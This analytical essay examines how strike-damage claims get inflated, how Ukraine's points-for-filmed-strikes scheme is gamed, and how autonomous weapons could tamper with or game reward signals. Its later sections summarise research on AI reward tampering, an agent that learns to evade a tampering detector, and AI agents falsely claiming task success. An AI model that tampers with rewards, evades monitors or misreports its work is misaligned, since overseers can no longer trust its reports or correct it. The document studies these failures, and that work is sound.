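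Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because an early satellite image shows the holes where the bombs went in but not the state of the machines deep underground. Defense.info reasonably objects that analysts were using overhead imagery to judge blast effects they could not see. The same lack of evidence also undermines its own conclusion that the strike certainly destroyed its targets. Inspectors might have settled the question, but they had no access to the bombed sites in the following months.

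The estimates also covered different things. A hall could be in ruins and the programme could still resume within months, if Iran had moved its enriched uranium and had spare centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, somewhere else. Estimating how long a programme has been delayed requires predicting what a government will decide to rebuild, which images of the damage can't show.

Israel attacked Iran's missile forces in the same war and said it had destroyed about half of their launchers. Outsiders could identify fewer than that in published images. The count is useful as a minimum, because a military does not release a video of every strike. But much of the footage came from the Israeli military, which chose what to publish, so the count was only partly independent of the claim. It could also be too high if the same launcher appeared in two videos or if one was a decoy.

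### Iran, 2026

In the war that began in February 2026, American forces had struck more than 12,300 targets in Iran by early April. US intelligence still judged that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact.

Both figures could be accurate, because the first counts attacks on every kind of target, from air defences to factories, while the second counts what remained of one kind. The number of strikes measures a military's effort, but an assessor who wants to know how many missiles Iran can fire needs to count what is left.

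Israeli estimates of the number of surviving launchers differed, partly because they treated launchers buried underground differently. Suppose a country has 400 launchers, and bombing destroys 120 and traps another 120 behind collapsed tunnel entrances. Using the same images, one agency could report that 70 percent survived by counting the buried launchers as surviving, while another could report 40 percent by counting them as lost.

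The better figure depends on the decision. A commander worried about tonight's missile attack can count a buried launcher as out of action, but one planning the next three months has to consider that a few bulldozers can return it to service. By May, journalists were reporting that Iran had restored access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. A March photograph of collapsed entrances could have supported a CONFIRMED assessment of physical damage but been a poor guide to what the sites could do in May.

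Later counts are harder to use as a test of the strikes because Iran was adding weapons. South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) cites June intelligence assessments that Iran had probably obtained Russian-made weapons during an eight-week truce. In mid-November, US officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Even the lower number was more than half the estimated prewar stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, which also cites an estimate that Iran could build about 50 ballistic missiles a month.

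At that rate, seven months of production would add 350 missiles. If Iran had 1,500 in November, about 1,150 of them would have survived from before the war, or fewer if some came from Russia. If it had 2,500, about 2,150 would have survived. The estimate's range of 1,000 missiles is nearly three times the number produced, so the November figure is weak evidence of how many missiles the bombing destroyed. Officials had low confidence in the estimate because missiles in storage are hard to track, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

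A president who believed Iran's missile arsenal was gone would expect a much weaker reply to a new attack than one who had read the estimate. Officials said that Iran's recovery had affected Trump's thinking about further strikes, and Stephen (2026) was still discussing the question in late November in *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?*

### How large the errors were and where they came from

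Outside checks lowered the attacker's figure in most of these cases, but by very different amounts:

| Claim | Later finding | Claim divided by finding |
|---|---|---|
| British crews, 1941: every crew counted had attacked its target | One in three came within five miles | 3 |
| Central Command, 1991: 388 Republican Guard tanks destroyed | About 166 to 194 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| F-117 wing, 1991: 1,677 hits | 1,142 with supporting video | 1.5 at most |
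| Joint Chiefs, 1991: 85 percent of Tomahawks hit | Roughly half at most | At least 1.7 |
| NATO, 1999: more than 120 tanks destroyed | 93 accepted as hit, 26 wrecks found | 1.3 to 4.6 |

A headquarters cannot apply one discount from this table to every claim. If the Army had credited only a third of the F-117's claims, as it did with the A-10, it would have accepted 559 hits, about half the number that had supporting video. The table probably also overstates the usual error, because investigators tend to examine claims that already look doubtful.

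Most of the errors can be explained without dishonesty. Air combat is a good comparison because each side can later check its claims against the other's losses. On 18 December 1939, German fighters attacked 22 British bombers near the German coast. The Germans believed their fighters and anti-aircraft guns had destroyed 36 bombers, but the British lost 12. The bombers' gunners thought they had destroyed 12 fighters, but German records give two or four. In a fast fight, several people can fire at the same aircraft and each sincerely report destroying it.

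The loosened definitions of a hit used in 1991 are more worrying for anyone assessing an autonomous weapon. The F-117 wing could raise its score without inventing an explosion, simply by counting a strike on the neighbouring bunker as a hit. Software rewarded for hits could come to exploit the same loose rule.

### When damage and function part company

Physical damage did predict lost function in some cases, most clearly in Iraq's electricity supply. Attacks on power plants and transformers cut generating capacity from about 9,500 megawatts to about 2,500 within days, and eventually to about 1,000. Baghdad and much of central and southern Iraq lost power, which anyone there could confirm.

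The attacks on oil did as much damage but had much less effect. The CIA estimated that bombing stopped more than 90 percent of Iraq's refining. But it destroyed only about a fifth of the storage capacity for refined fuel, and Iraqi units already had enough fuel for weeks or months, while the ground war ended in 100 hours. An accurate report that the refineries were out of action could therefore have led a commander to expect, wrongly, that Iraqi tanks would run out of fuel.

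The target list for Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was incomplete. Wartime assessments rated 16 of the 21 known sites as destroyed. United Nations inspectors later found many more sites, which meant the bombing had hit less than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear facilities. Better pictures of the 21 sites would not have revealed the missing facilities, which were elsewhere.

Iraq's rate of Scud launches shows that a functional indicator can also mislead. Iraq fired about five Scuds a day in the first ten days of the war and then about one a day, and the Defense Department credited the drop to the hunt for mobile launchers. But GAO found no confirmed case of a mobile launcher being destroyed, and no consistent link between the number of hunting flights and the number of launches. In the last week of the war, the rate rose to three a day. The earlier drop may have meant that the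 crews were hiding or saving missiles, so it was weak evidence that the launchers had been destroyed.

### Pressure on the assessors

Even if a satellite is independent of the weapon, the analyst who reads its images may work for someone who has already announced success. None of the technical tests of a source's independence will detect this problem, because it arises after the images are collected, when the analyst interprets them.

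The Independent accused NATO of never publishing the first ground survey from Kosovo and replacing it with a second report that was "more to the liking of Nato and the Pentagon". Defenders of the second report reply that the ground survey was only one part of the assessment, and that a fuller study would naturally find more hits than a search for wrecks. Both accounts fit the numbers. If NATO had published the first survey alongside the second, readers could have seen which new evidence had raised the total.

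After the 2025 strikes on Iran, the White House called the leaked DIA assessment "flat-out wrong". Two months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason, so the public record does not establish that Hegseth dismissed him because of the assessment. Other analysts could still draw that conclusion, and fear for their careers could influence their reports even if they falsify nothing. An analyst can lead with "tunnel entrances collapsed, CONFIRMED" and leave "site out of action, POSSIBLE" for a later page, knowing that an official will read out the first finding.

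Israeli leaders' announcements have also conflicted with estimates. Ben Ari (2026), writing in Hebrew on the news site ynet, contrasted Prime Minister Netanyahu's statements about crushing Iran's missile programme with an unnamed Israeli source's warning that Tehran was rearming. The source's anonymity is a sign of how hard it can be to contradict such a claim openly.

Most of the corrections that got through came from people who did not answer to the attacker. Butt worked in the War Cabinet secretariat, and Cherwell could take Butt's findings straight to Churchill over Bomber Command's objections. The House committee and GAO answered to Congress. Such outside checks also have drawbacks. GAO's classified report appeared more than five years after the Gulf War, too late to affect decisions in it, and the Defense Department decided how much of the report the public could read.

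A headquarters can get some of the protection of an outside check sooner if each analyst's first judgement is filed before any official announces a result. Keeping that judgement on file also guards against influence from the weapon's report. Anyone who later changes the assessment should have to sign the change and name the new evidence. A commander could still ignore or overrule the assessment, but doing so would leave a record for a later investigator to find.

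## Ukraine's rewards for filmed strikes

Since August 2024, Ukraine has given military units points for strikes that officials can confirm on video. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment. The programme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, is the closest real case to a weapon rewarded for verified damage, although the reward goes to people. About 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units were taking part by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

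The rewards are large enough to affect what a unit does. Ukrinform (2026), the state news agency, reported in November that National Guard units had collected more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million. That is about $115 a point, so a unit can buy nearly $1,400 of equipment with the 12 points it gets for an infantry casualty.

### How a strike becomes points

Many of the strikes use an FPV (first-person-view) drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera. The drone explodes on impact, so its video stops before the damage begins. In Shevko (2025), *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, a pilot called Denys N. explains that a claim needs both this approach video and close-up footage of the destruction from a second drone, such as a Mavic (a small commercial quadcopter). The Ukrainian term for such confirmation is об'єктивний контроль, "objective control".

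A May 2026 Washington Post article, *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, reports that each submission should have at least two supporting videos. It describes a pair from April 2026. In the first, a Russian soldier throws up his hands and runs before the picture cuts out. In the second, a surveillance drone zooms in on his motionless body.

The unit uploads its evidence to Delta, the military's battlefield-management system. Reviewers in Kyiv check time stamps and look for proof of destruction, as Barker (2025) reports in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*. They credit the target as "hit" or "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Shuster (2025), in *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*, describes a board of experts and officers that verifies the strikes and adds up the points each month. The unit then orders equipment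 from an online store, Brave1 Market.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's guide, *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*, mentions only "video and photographic evidence" and has no rule about who flies the second drone. In June 2025, staff from the Ministry of Digital Transformation and the state communications service were checking the claims. A Cabinet resolution that summer gave the job to Brave1, the government technology agency that runs the store, according to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*.

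Ukraine reported striking more than 151,000 targets in March 2026, or nearly 4,900 a day. If all of these went through the programme and the footage of each took five minutes to check, checkers would need about 50 eight-hour shifts a day.

Software may take over some of this work. In early 2026 the defence ministry announced Mission Control, a part of Delta that automates the collection of data on drone missions (UNN's *Mission Control for drone management in DELTA is being launched*). In April Mykhailo Fedorov, who created ePoints and is now defence minister, said the ministry was improving video verification. Neither announcement describes software that accepts or rejects claims. But if Mission Control logs flight times and positions without the crew's input, analysts could check the crew's videos against those logs.

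### Who controls the second video

The second drone can show the target after the explosion, but it often belongs to the unit that gains the points. *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare* describes one team launching an attack drone and a reconnaissance drone within seconds of each other, while other teams nearby launched their own drones to compete for the same kill.

Tracing the evidence link by link gives a mixed result:

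| Link | Who controls it | Do they gain points from a confirmed strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Often the striking unit | Yes |
| Tasking | Often the striking unit | Yes |
| Transmission | The unit that uploads the files | Yes |
| Interpretation | Analysts in Kyiv | No |
| Record | Brave1 and the defence ministry | No |

British bombers in 1941 had a better safeguard against selective recording, because releasing the bombs triggered the camera. A Ukrainian crew chooses when to film and may also choose what to send. In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), two US Army lawyers note that press accounts do not specify whether units must submit all their footage, so a unit might leave out questionable attacks.

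Choosing where a clip ends can also change its value. In October 2025, Barker reported that crews earned 12 points for killing a Russian soldier and 8 for wounding one. A crew could gain four points by ending the clip while a wounded man lay still, without altering the footage. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement* reports that Brave1's director has since described the award as 12 points for inflicting a casualty. If deaths and serious wounds now earn the same, that incentive is gone, but readers can no longer tell from the points how many of the casualties might return to the front.

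Even so, two matching videos are much harder to invent than a number in a written report. The founder of one drone unit told Shuster that the programme was an antidote to inflated claims, although his unit was in the top ten and had reason to like it. Rivalry between units is another check, but it does more to verify who hit a target than how badly the target was damaged. When two units film the same burning vehicle, each has a reason to dispute the other's claim to have hit it, but not to dispute that the vehicle burned.

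The analysts in Kyiv earn no points, but Brave1 has an interest in high totals because it came up with the programme and officials cite rising totals as evidence that it works. Publishing the share of claims that analysts reject and having an outside auditor recheck a random sample would make those totals more convincing.

### Strikes that earned nothing

A strict video rule also excludes real successes. Denys N. said his crew had recently hit 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three vehicles, but crews need two videos to claim such strikes and often lack one. The attack drone's video may cut out just before impact, or the second drone may be busy correcting artillery fire.

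Distance makes confirmation harder. A member of the 411th regiment told Shevko that its drones flew 10 or even 15 kilometres behind the Russian front, but that missions the unit could not confirm did not count. Suppose a drone destroys its target on 40 percent of missions wherever it flies, and a second drone films 80 percent of the successes near the front but only 20 percent of those far behind it. For a 40-point target, the average mission earns

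0.40 × 0.80 × 40 = 12.8 points near the front, and

0.40 × 0.20 × 40 = 3.2 points far behind it.

The distant target would have to be worth four times as many points to be equally attractive. Otherwise, a unit that responds to points would stay close to the front, even if distant targets mattered more.

The rule can also give one unit more equipment than another that destroys just as much. If two units each destroy 20 vehicles, but one films 18 of them and the other films 9, the first earns twice as many points. It can then buy more surveillance drones and film even more of its strikes. Denys compared the programme to football's Premier League, where a team that starts without good equipment never catches up.

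Confirmed destruction earns no points if the target is not on the list of scored targets. A pilot with the call sign Red told Barker that another team had beaten his to an armoured vehicle, so his team burned the log raft it was towing. They earned no points for the raft, although it might have carried Russian troops across a river.

### How changing the points changed the targets

The official values are classified, so the following figures come from officials, soldiers and press reports:

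| Target | Points, with the date of the change or report |
|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 2 in August 2024, 6 from October 2024, 12 by June 2025 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 in October 2025 |
| Tank | 20 if damaged and 40 if destroyed, in both July and October 2025 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 in July 2025, up to 70 in October 2025 |
| Drone operator killed | 3.2 in June 2025, 25 in October 2025, twice an infantryman's value in spring 2026 |
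| Geran-4 or Geran-5 jet drone shot down | Five times the value of an ordinary Shahed drone, from December 2026 |

The reports conflict on how many points a soldier was worth and when. Shevko gives the first value as 3 points, but Fedorov told Shuster that it was 4 before it rose to 6. Barker dates the rise from 6 to 12 to May 2025, while Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page, dates a doubling to September. Shevko reported the 12-point value on 8 June, so May fits better.

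Because killing a soldier initially earned few points, some drone teams chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry advanced close to Ukrainian positions, according to Shevko. If a tank was already worth 40 points in August 2024, it was worth the same as 20 dead soldiers. By June 2025, it was worth the same as three or four.

Fedorov told Shuster that after one increase in the reward, "the kill count doubled in a month". In September 2025, drone teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers, twice as many as in October 2024. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025) attributes the rise partly to the higher reward. But Russia was also sending more small groups of infantry and keeping its vehicles farther back, and the programme had grown from 95 units, probably at its launch, to more than 400.

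Higher rewards can also raise the number of confirmed kills even if Russian losses stay the same. Suppose units kill 1,000 Russian soldiers a month and film 40 percent of the deaths, which gives 400 confirmed kills. If officials triple the points, units have more reason to send a second drone to film the result. If they then film 80 percent of the deaths, confirmed kills double to 800, but Russia still loses 1,000 soldiers a month. To tell whether units are killing more soldiers or just filming more of the deaths, officials would need an estimate of Russian losses that doesn't depend on the units' videos.

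The same caution applies to the mix of targets. *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (Military Times, 2026) cites official figures of nearly 240,000 drone strikes on personnel and 29,000 on heavy vehicles. The points favoured the shift towards infantry, but Red said that by autumn 2025 his team hardly ever saw a vehicle.

Later changes to the rewards drew units towards harder targets. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said soldiers now had a reason to attack barracks, infrastructure and even trucks more than 100 kilometres from the front. She called the points one of several factors in Ukraine's recent progress (Business Insider's *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026)). Officials also removed the distance limit on rewards for locating Russian drone crews, according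 to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. The 2025 complaint about unrewarded distant missions may therefore be partly out of date, though a higher reward does not help a unit that still cannot film the result.

Ukraine was slow to correct the reward for killing drone operators. In June 2025 the officer Oleksandr Karpiuk complained that killing a skilled operator earned 3.2 points and killing an ordinary infantryman earned 12, although the operator was far more dangerous. By October killing an operator earned 25 points, but until the change the scoring had encouraged units to target infantrymen instead.

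### Contested hits and disabled vehicles

A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that they deliberately attacked Russian vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. A drone commander with the call sign Stun described similar disputes to Barker, in which several units argued in chats over who had hit a vehicle first.

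The attacks on disabled vehicles matter most for damage assessment, because the second drone can film a real explosion on a real Russian vehicle and still achieve almost nothing. This is a mild form of staging, but it can be useful, since burning an immobilised tank prevents a crew from towing it away and repairing it. An analyst would need to know the vehicle's condition before the strike and the chance that the Russians could recover it. If one unit earns 20 points for immobilising a tank and another earns 40 for burning it, the programme awards 60 points for one tank. If all claims for a vehicle were filed under one number, officials could cap the total at 40 and divide it between the units.

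Shevko reports two more side effects. Some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, and others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions exposed. Video of a strike cannot show either problem, because the harm happens elsewhere.

Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames selfish commanders, who he says are a minority. He told Shevko about a joint operation with another brigade in which each commander insisted that the other take credit for a contested vehicle. He also told the Guardian that orders sometimes require his pilots to hit low-value targets. Other soldiers partly support him. The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and received mixed responses. Some soldiers praised the programme, saying it replaced lost equipment and motivated exhausted troops.

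Officials raise the points for a target because they expect units to pursue it, and they credit the incentive when units do. They therefore cannot treat the incentive as irrelevant when it leads a unit to attack a wreck, although Fedorenko is right that commanders under the same rules can behave differently. It is unclear how common such attacks are, because the evidence consists of individual accounts, and Fedorenko leads one of the regiments that have done best under the programme.

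### What the recorded strikes can and cannot measure

Officials value the programme for its data as well as its effect on morale. Fedorov told the Guardian that the uploads show which targets units hit, how far those targets are from the front and which drones the units used. Successful units can then teach others. According to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site, the defence ministry also uses ePoints data to decide which drones to buy.

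The main weakness of the reward system is that units have no reason to upload failures. Suppose two drone models each destroy 50 targets, one in 100 flights and the other in 200. If crews film 40 of each model's successes, the uploads make the models look equally good, although the second needs twice as many flights per target destroyed. Uploads also undercount the successes of a model that loses its video feed shortly before impact, because its crews will confirm fewer of them.

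Euromaidan Press reports that the growing collection of verified strikes is also being used to train AI models. A collection made up mostly of successes would be poor training data for damage-assessment software. It would show many burning tanks but few that survived behind a cloud of smoke, which are the cases the software most needs to recognise. Assessors also couldn't use it to calculate how often a convincing video follows a failed strike, which they need for a likelihood ratio. Officials could fill the gap by awarding a few points for complete footage of every mission, whatever the result, though the analysts would then have more to watch.

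### What carries over to a machine

Ukraine's experience gives good reason to expect that an autonomous weapon rewarded for filmed damage would favour targets it can film, exploit loose definitions of success and neglect whatever earns no reward. It could do all of this without faking any video. The incentive already extends to drones with some autonomy. Fedorov told Shuster in September 2025 that drones whose AI decides when to fire could take part in the scheme, because "a kill is a kill". In March 2026 the ministry added a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems (*Updated e-Points system*).

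The points go to the unit, so they do not train the drone's software directly. But units will tend to buy the models that earn the most points, and manufacturers will copy those models, including any that score well because they film strikes better.

Soldiers also have motives that software lacks. A crew that ignores approaching infantry to chase a tank may be killed as a result, and another commander, Andriy Poltoratskyi, told the Guardian that competition stops when the Russians launch an offensive. Software would adjust in that way only if its developers had built in or rewarded that behavior. Soldiers can also complain to a journalist about their own side's tricks, as Dymytro did. A bad habit may stay within one brigade, but a software update can copy it to every drone in the fleet overnight.

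Engineers can run the same software through thousands of simulated strikes, change only the points awarded, and count how often it reports success after a miss. Officials can't rerun a brigade's month at the front, but whenever they change a point value, they can run a similar test by sending drones from a unit with no stake in the result to inspect a random sample of claimed targets before and after the change. If the share of false or worthless claims rises with the points, the reward is corrupting the evidence.

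## How a weapon could still mislead an outside observer

Suppose developers reward a drone only when an outside source confirms that it destroyed its target. Altering its own report then earns the drone no reward, so training no longer favours false reports. But outside confirmation can't rule out staged evidence of destruction in the same way, because every strike changes the scene that the outside source observes.

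Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) state the argument precisely in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A system has an incentive to cause an event as a means to reward only if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it receives. They draw these causal links as arrows in a diagram. The incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's actions through the event to the reward, but such a chain does not prove that the incentive exists.

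When a drone is scored on its own video, its software can affect the reward through that video. Scoring from satellite images removes this route. The drone can still affect the reward by bombing the power station, which changes the satellite image. Developers have to keep this second route, because a drone whose strikes had no effect on its reward could never learn to hit turbines.

The earlier invented figures show both effects. When the drone's own reports decided the score, more false reports raised its rewards from 59 to 81 per 100 missions, although it still destroyed only 60 targets. Now let drone A decide instead. It is the outside drone that detects 80 percent of real kills and wrongly reports damage after 5 percent of failures. The attacking drone earns

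60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.05 = 50

rewards, whatever it reports. But if it comes to start fires that make 60 percent of its failures look like kills, it earns 48 + 24 = 72. To earn 72 by aiming better, it would have to destroy 89 percent of its targets.

Outside evidence can stop a weapon from earning rewards through false reports only if that evidence decides every reward. If a headquarters audits strikes with satellite images but the developers keep training the weapon from mission reports, the audit will catch some false reports while the training keeps producing them. Everitt and colleagues also don't expect isolating or encrypting the scoring to work indefinitely, because a capable enough system may find a way around most defences.

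Removing the incentive to lie also doesn't make the drone's report accurate, because a wrong report isn't penalized if reports never affect the reward. Developers could reward the drone when its report matches the outside source, but it would then learn to predict what that source will find. If an oil fire made intact turbines look destroyed in satellite images, the highest-scoring report would be "turbines destroyed".

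### Tampering with a measurement and gaming a rule

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the scoring process from gaming a poorly specified reward. Tampering can change the scoring program or the information that reaches it. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a fault in its satellite-navigation receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. Gaming leaves the program and its information intact, but the system reaches a state that the program scores highly and its designers did not want.

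Suppose the drone at the power station earns a reward when a satellite image shows the turbine hall in ruins. If it bombs the building next door and covers the intact hall with rubble, it is tampering, because the image no longer reflects the state of the hall. Now suppose the drone earns a reward for any large fire on the site. If it burns the oil tanks, it is gaming the rule, because it meets the rule exactly and the image of the fire is accurate.

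The two cases need different remedies. An infrared camera could show that the hall under the rubble is still warm, but a better camera would only record the oil fire in more detail, so the developers have to rewrite the rule.

Some cases are hard to classify. If someone holds a picture in front of a camera, the camera still accurately records what is in front of it, but most people would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare the observation with the features that matter to the task. For the power station, someone must write down beforehand that the megawatts matter and the condition of the roof does not. The staging an assessor encounters includes both kinds of case.

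### Which phase of assessment would expose it

A weapon scored by an honest outside source could still earn unearned rewards in several ways:

| Behaviour | Where it can pass unnoticed | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Staging a large fire near the target | Phase 1 under smoke; Phase 2 on the same day | Phase 1 after the smoke clears; Phase 2 the next day |
| Preferring targets that look destroyed when hit | Phases 1 and 2, since each strike succeeded | Phase 3 |
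| Striking wrecks or decoys | Phases 1 and 2 without earlier observations | Phases 1 and 2 with them; Phase 3 |
| Preferring strikes nobody can check | Phases 1 and 2, which have no evidence | Phase 3, if the claims are large enough |
| Meeting the physical test while the target still works | Phase 1 | Phase 2, and often Phase 3 |

Staging works best against a single look at a predictable time. Suppose a satellite passes at half past ten. If attacks at ten o'clock earn more rewards than attacks at midnight, because smoke still covers the site when the satellite arrives, training can favour ten o'clock even if the drone's software has no data on the satellite's schedule. A second look the next morning would show an intact hall. Phase 2 evidence can also mislead for a few hours, since a station that shuts down as a precaution supplies no power. The oil fire was a real success if the commander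 needed a blackout for only one evening, but a failure if the aim was a month without power.

A preference for visibly destroyed targets is harder to notice because every report is true. A burning fuel lorry is easy to recognise from above, while a destroyed bunker may show only a small hole. Developers can correct for this by dividing each reward by the chance that the source would confirm a real success. If the source confirms 90 percent of destroyed lorries and 30 percent of destroyed bunkers, a confirmed lorry gets a reward of 1 / 0.90 = 1.1 and a confirmed bunker gets 1 / 0.30 = 3.3. The correction also magnifies the source's mistakes. If it wrongly confirms 5 percent of failed bunker strikes, each failure gets an average reward of 0.17. Without a correction, the problem is likely to become clear only in Phase 3, when the enemy has lost hundreds of lorries but its command bunkers still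 work.

Ukrainian soldiers have described colleagues striking disabled vehicles for points, and software could learn to do the same. The incentive to strike decoys may be even stronger. Suppose a drone hits 30 percent of the mobile launchers it attacks, because they drive away, and 90 percent of the decoys, because they don't. If the outside source cannot distinguish decoys from launchers, decoys earn three times as much credit per attack, and training turns mistaken strikes on decoys into a preference for them. A picture taken before the strike would show whether the target was already a wreck. A record of earlier activity would help with decoys, because burning an apparent launcher that had never moved or transmitted is no evidence that it lost any function. Phase 3 assessment would also show missile launches continuing at the old rate if the strikes were hitting decoys.

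How developers score missing evidence determines whether a drone gains by striking where nobody can check the result. The earlier rule rewarded every success report that nobody contradicted, so the drone gained by attacking under cloud. If developers reward only confirmed strikes, training favours open country and neglects targets under cloud. If they instead leave unchecked strikes out of the average, the drone can raise its score by attacking hard targets under cloud. Suppose it attacks equal numbers of easy and hard targets, and destroys 80 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. If it attacks the easy ones in the open and the hard ones under cloud, its measured success rate is 80 percent, but its true rate is 60 percent.

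Phase 3 can catch large false claims of this kind. If a drone has supposedly destroyed 30 of the 40 radars in an air-defence network, but the network still tracks aircraft along the whole border, many of those claims are probably wrong. Phase 3 would not catch false claims about two radars, because the network's tracking would look the same whether or not they had been destroyed.

Finally, the drone can pass the physical test while leaving the target working. If the test is the collapse of 200 square metres of turbine hall roof, the drone may learn to hit the workshop at the end of the hall, where the roof is weakest. A Phase 1 assessment of "severe damage, CONFIRMED" would be correct, but a Phase 2 check would show the station still delivering 800 megawatts.

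Rewarding lost function instead creates other problems. If three drones attack and the station stops, all three earn the reward, even if one only hit the car park. The station also stops if a bomb kills its operators or drives them from the control room, so rewarding lost output alone would also reward an unlawful attack on civilians. Developers would need to combine evidence of lost function with evidence of what each drone hit and whom it harmed.

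### Experiments with tampering incentives

Researchers have tested some remedies in simulations. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained software agents to collect apples in a 3D world. The simulator stored each agent's score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average true score of 1.0. A comparison agent, trained on true rewards that it could not alter, averaged 14.8. It still disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, although it had nothing to gain.

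Uesato and colleagues' remedy, decoupled approval, separates the action an agent takes from the action a supervisor rates. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities, carries out one, and learns from the supervisor's rating of the other.

Suppose collecting an apple deserves a rating of 1, pushing the blocks deserves 0, and pushing them adds 10 to the displayed rating. In ordinary training, an apple earns 1 and a push earns 10, so the agent learns to push. With decoupling, if the agent pushes the blocks, a question about apples produces a rating of 11 and a question about pushing produces 10. If the agent collects an apple instead, the ratings are 1 and 0. Either way, apples are rated one point higher than pushing, so the added 10 gives pushing no advantage.

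Agents trained with two versions of the method tampered in 6 and 12 percent of episodes, with true scores of 13.7 and 11.9. Agents that learned from the same approval without decoupling tampered in 18 and 26 percent, so approval alone reduced tampering and decoupling reduced it further. The method assumes that the supervisor rates actions accurately and that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. The second assumption would fail if an action raised only its own rating, and Uesato and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings.

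A supervisor could rate a drone's proposed attacks, such as "bomb the turbines" and "bomb the oil tanks", without relying on the drone's later report. That would remove much of the benefit of doctoring the report. But if the supervisor wrongly believed that an oil fire would stop the station for a month, training would still favour bombing the tanks. A commander also can't tell from a plan's approval whether the strike worked.

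The same experiments tested a more obvious remedy, which was to train a detector on examples of tampering and penalise the agent whenever the detector fired. The detector caught a tampering agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered in 84 percent of episodes. In 46 percent, it did so without setting off the detector.

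The 2023 story of a simulated drone that attacked its operator for points is not evidence of how weapons behave. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) traces it to a talk in London by Colonel Tucker Hamilton. In his telling, the drone was trained not to attack the operator and got around the penalty by destroying the communication tower the operator used. Hamilton later said that he "misspoke" and that this was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

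Another approach looks for signs of tampering inside the software. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* tests it on four sets of text examples. In one set, a short program puts a diamond in a simulated vault, and three measurements check the contents for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. Other lines of code may replace the diamond with an equally hard rock and overwrite the functions that report shine and name, so that all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

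The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then searched the models' internal activity for signs of whether the diamond was really there. They had reliable answers only for easy cases in which nobody had tampered. One method treated cases where the measurements disagreed as probable tampering, then looked for the same internal pattern in cases where the measurements all agreed. For a drone, the easy cases could be strikes on a test range, where engineers can inspect the target.

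Such methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets, but not by enough to rely on. None clearly helped identify faulty programs that passed all their tests. On a set of stories about an AI that fakes its profits, some methods ranked fakes above real successes more often than not. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, so the results don't show how well the methods would catch tampering that software had learned.

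### AI agents that report success after failing

By 2026, ordinary AI agents produced so many false success reports that researchers no longer had to invent them. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task with software tools or a robot.

The robot tests most closely resemble the use of a weapon. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave two leading agents, Claude Code and Codex, control of robot arms for 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. A separate program judged the outcome from the recorded movements and did not tell the agent the result. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed attempts, and Codex in 70.9 percent.

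Even if Claude Code claimed completion after every success, its claim would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.821 = 1.22. A report that weak would raise the probability that a strike succeeded from 60 percent to only 65 percent.

Obstacles and pressure can both lead AI agents to make false reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple reading, writing and searching tasks under conditions that hindered them, and found that all of them hid failures or claimed work they had not done. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents under pressure to report success often recognised the true state of the work but overstated it. The risk was greatest when the recipient saw only the final report, as is usually the case for an analyst reading a drone's mission message.

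But AI agents can give misleading reports even without pressure. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, with no instruction to hide anything, and checked the record of which files each agent had opened. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Of the 988 runs with no admitted gap, only 366 (37 percent) had covered every file. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

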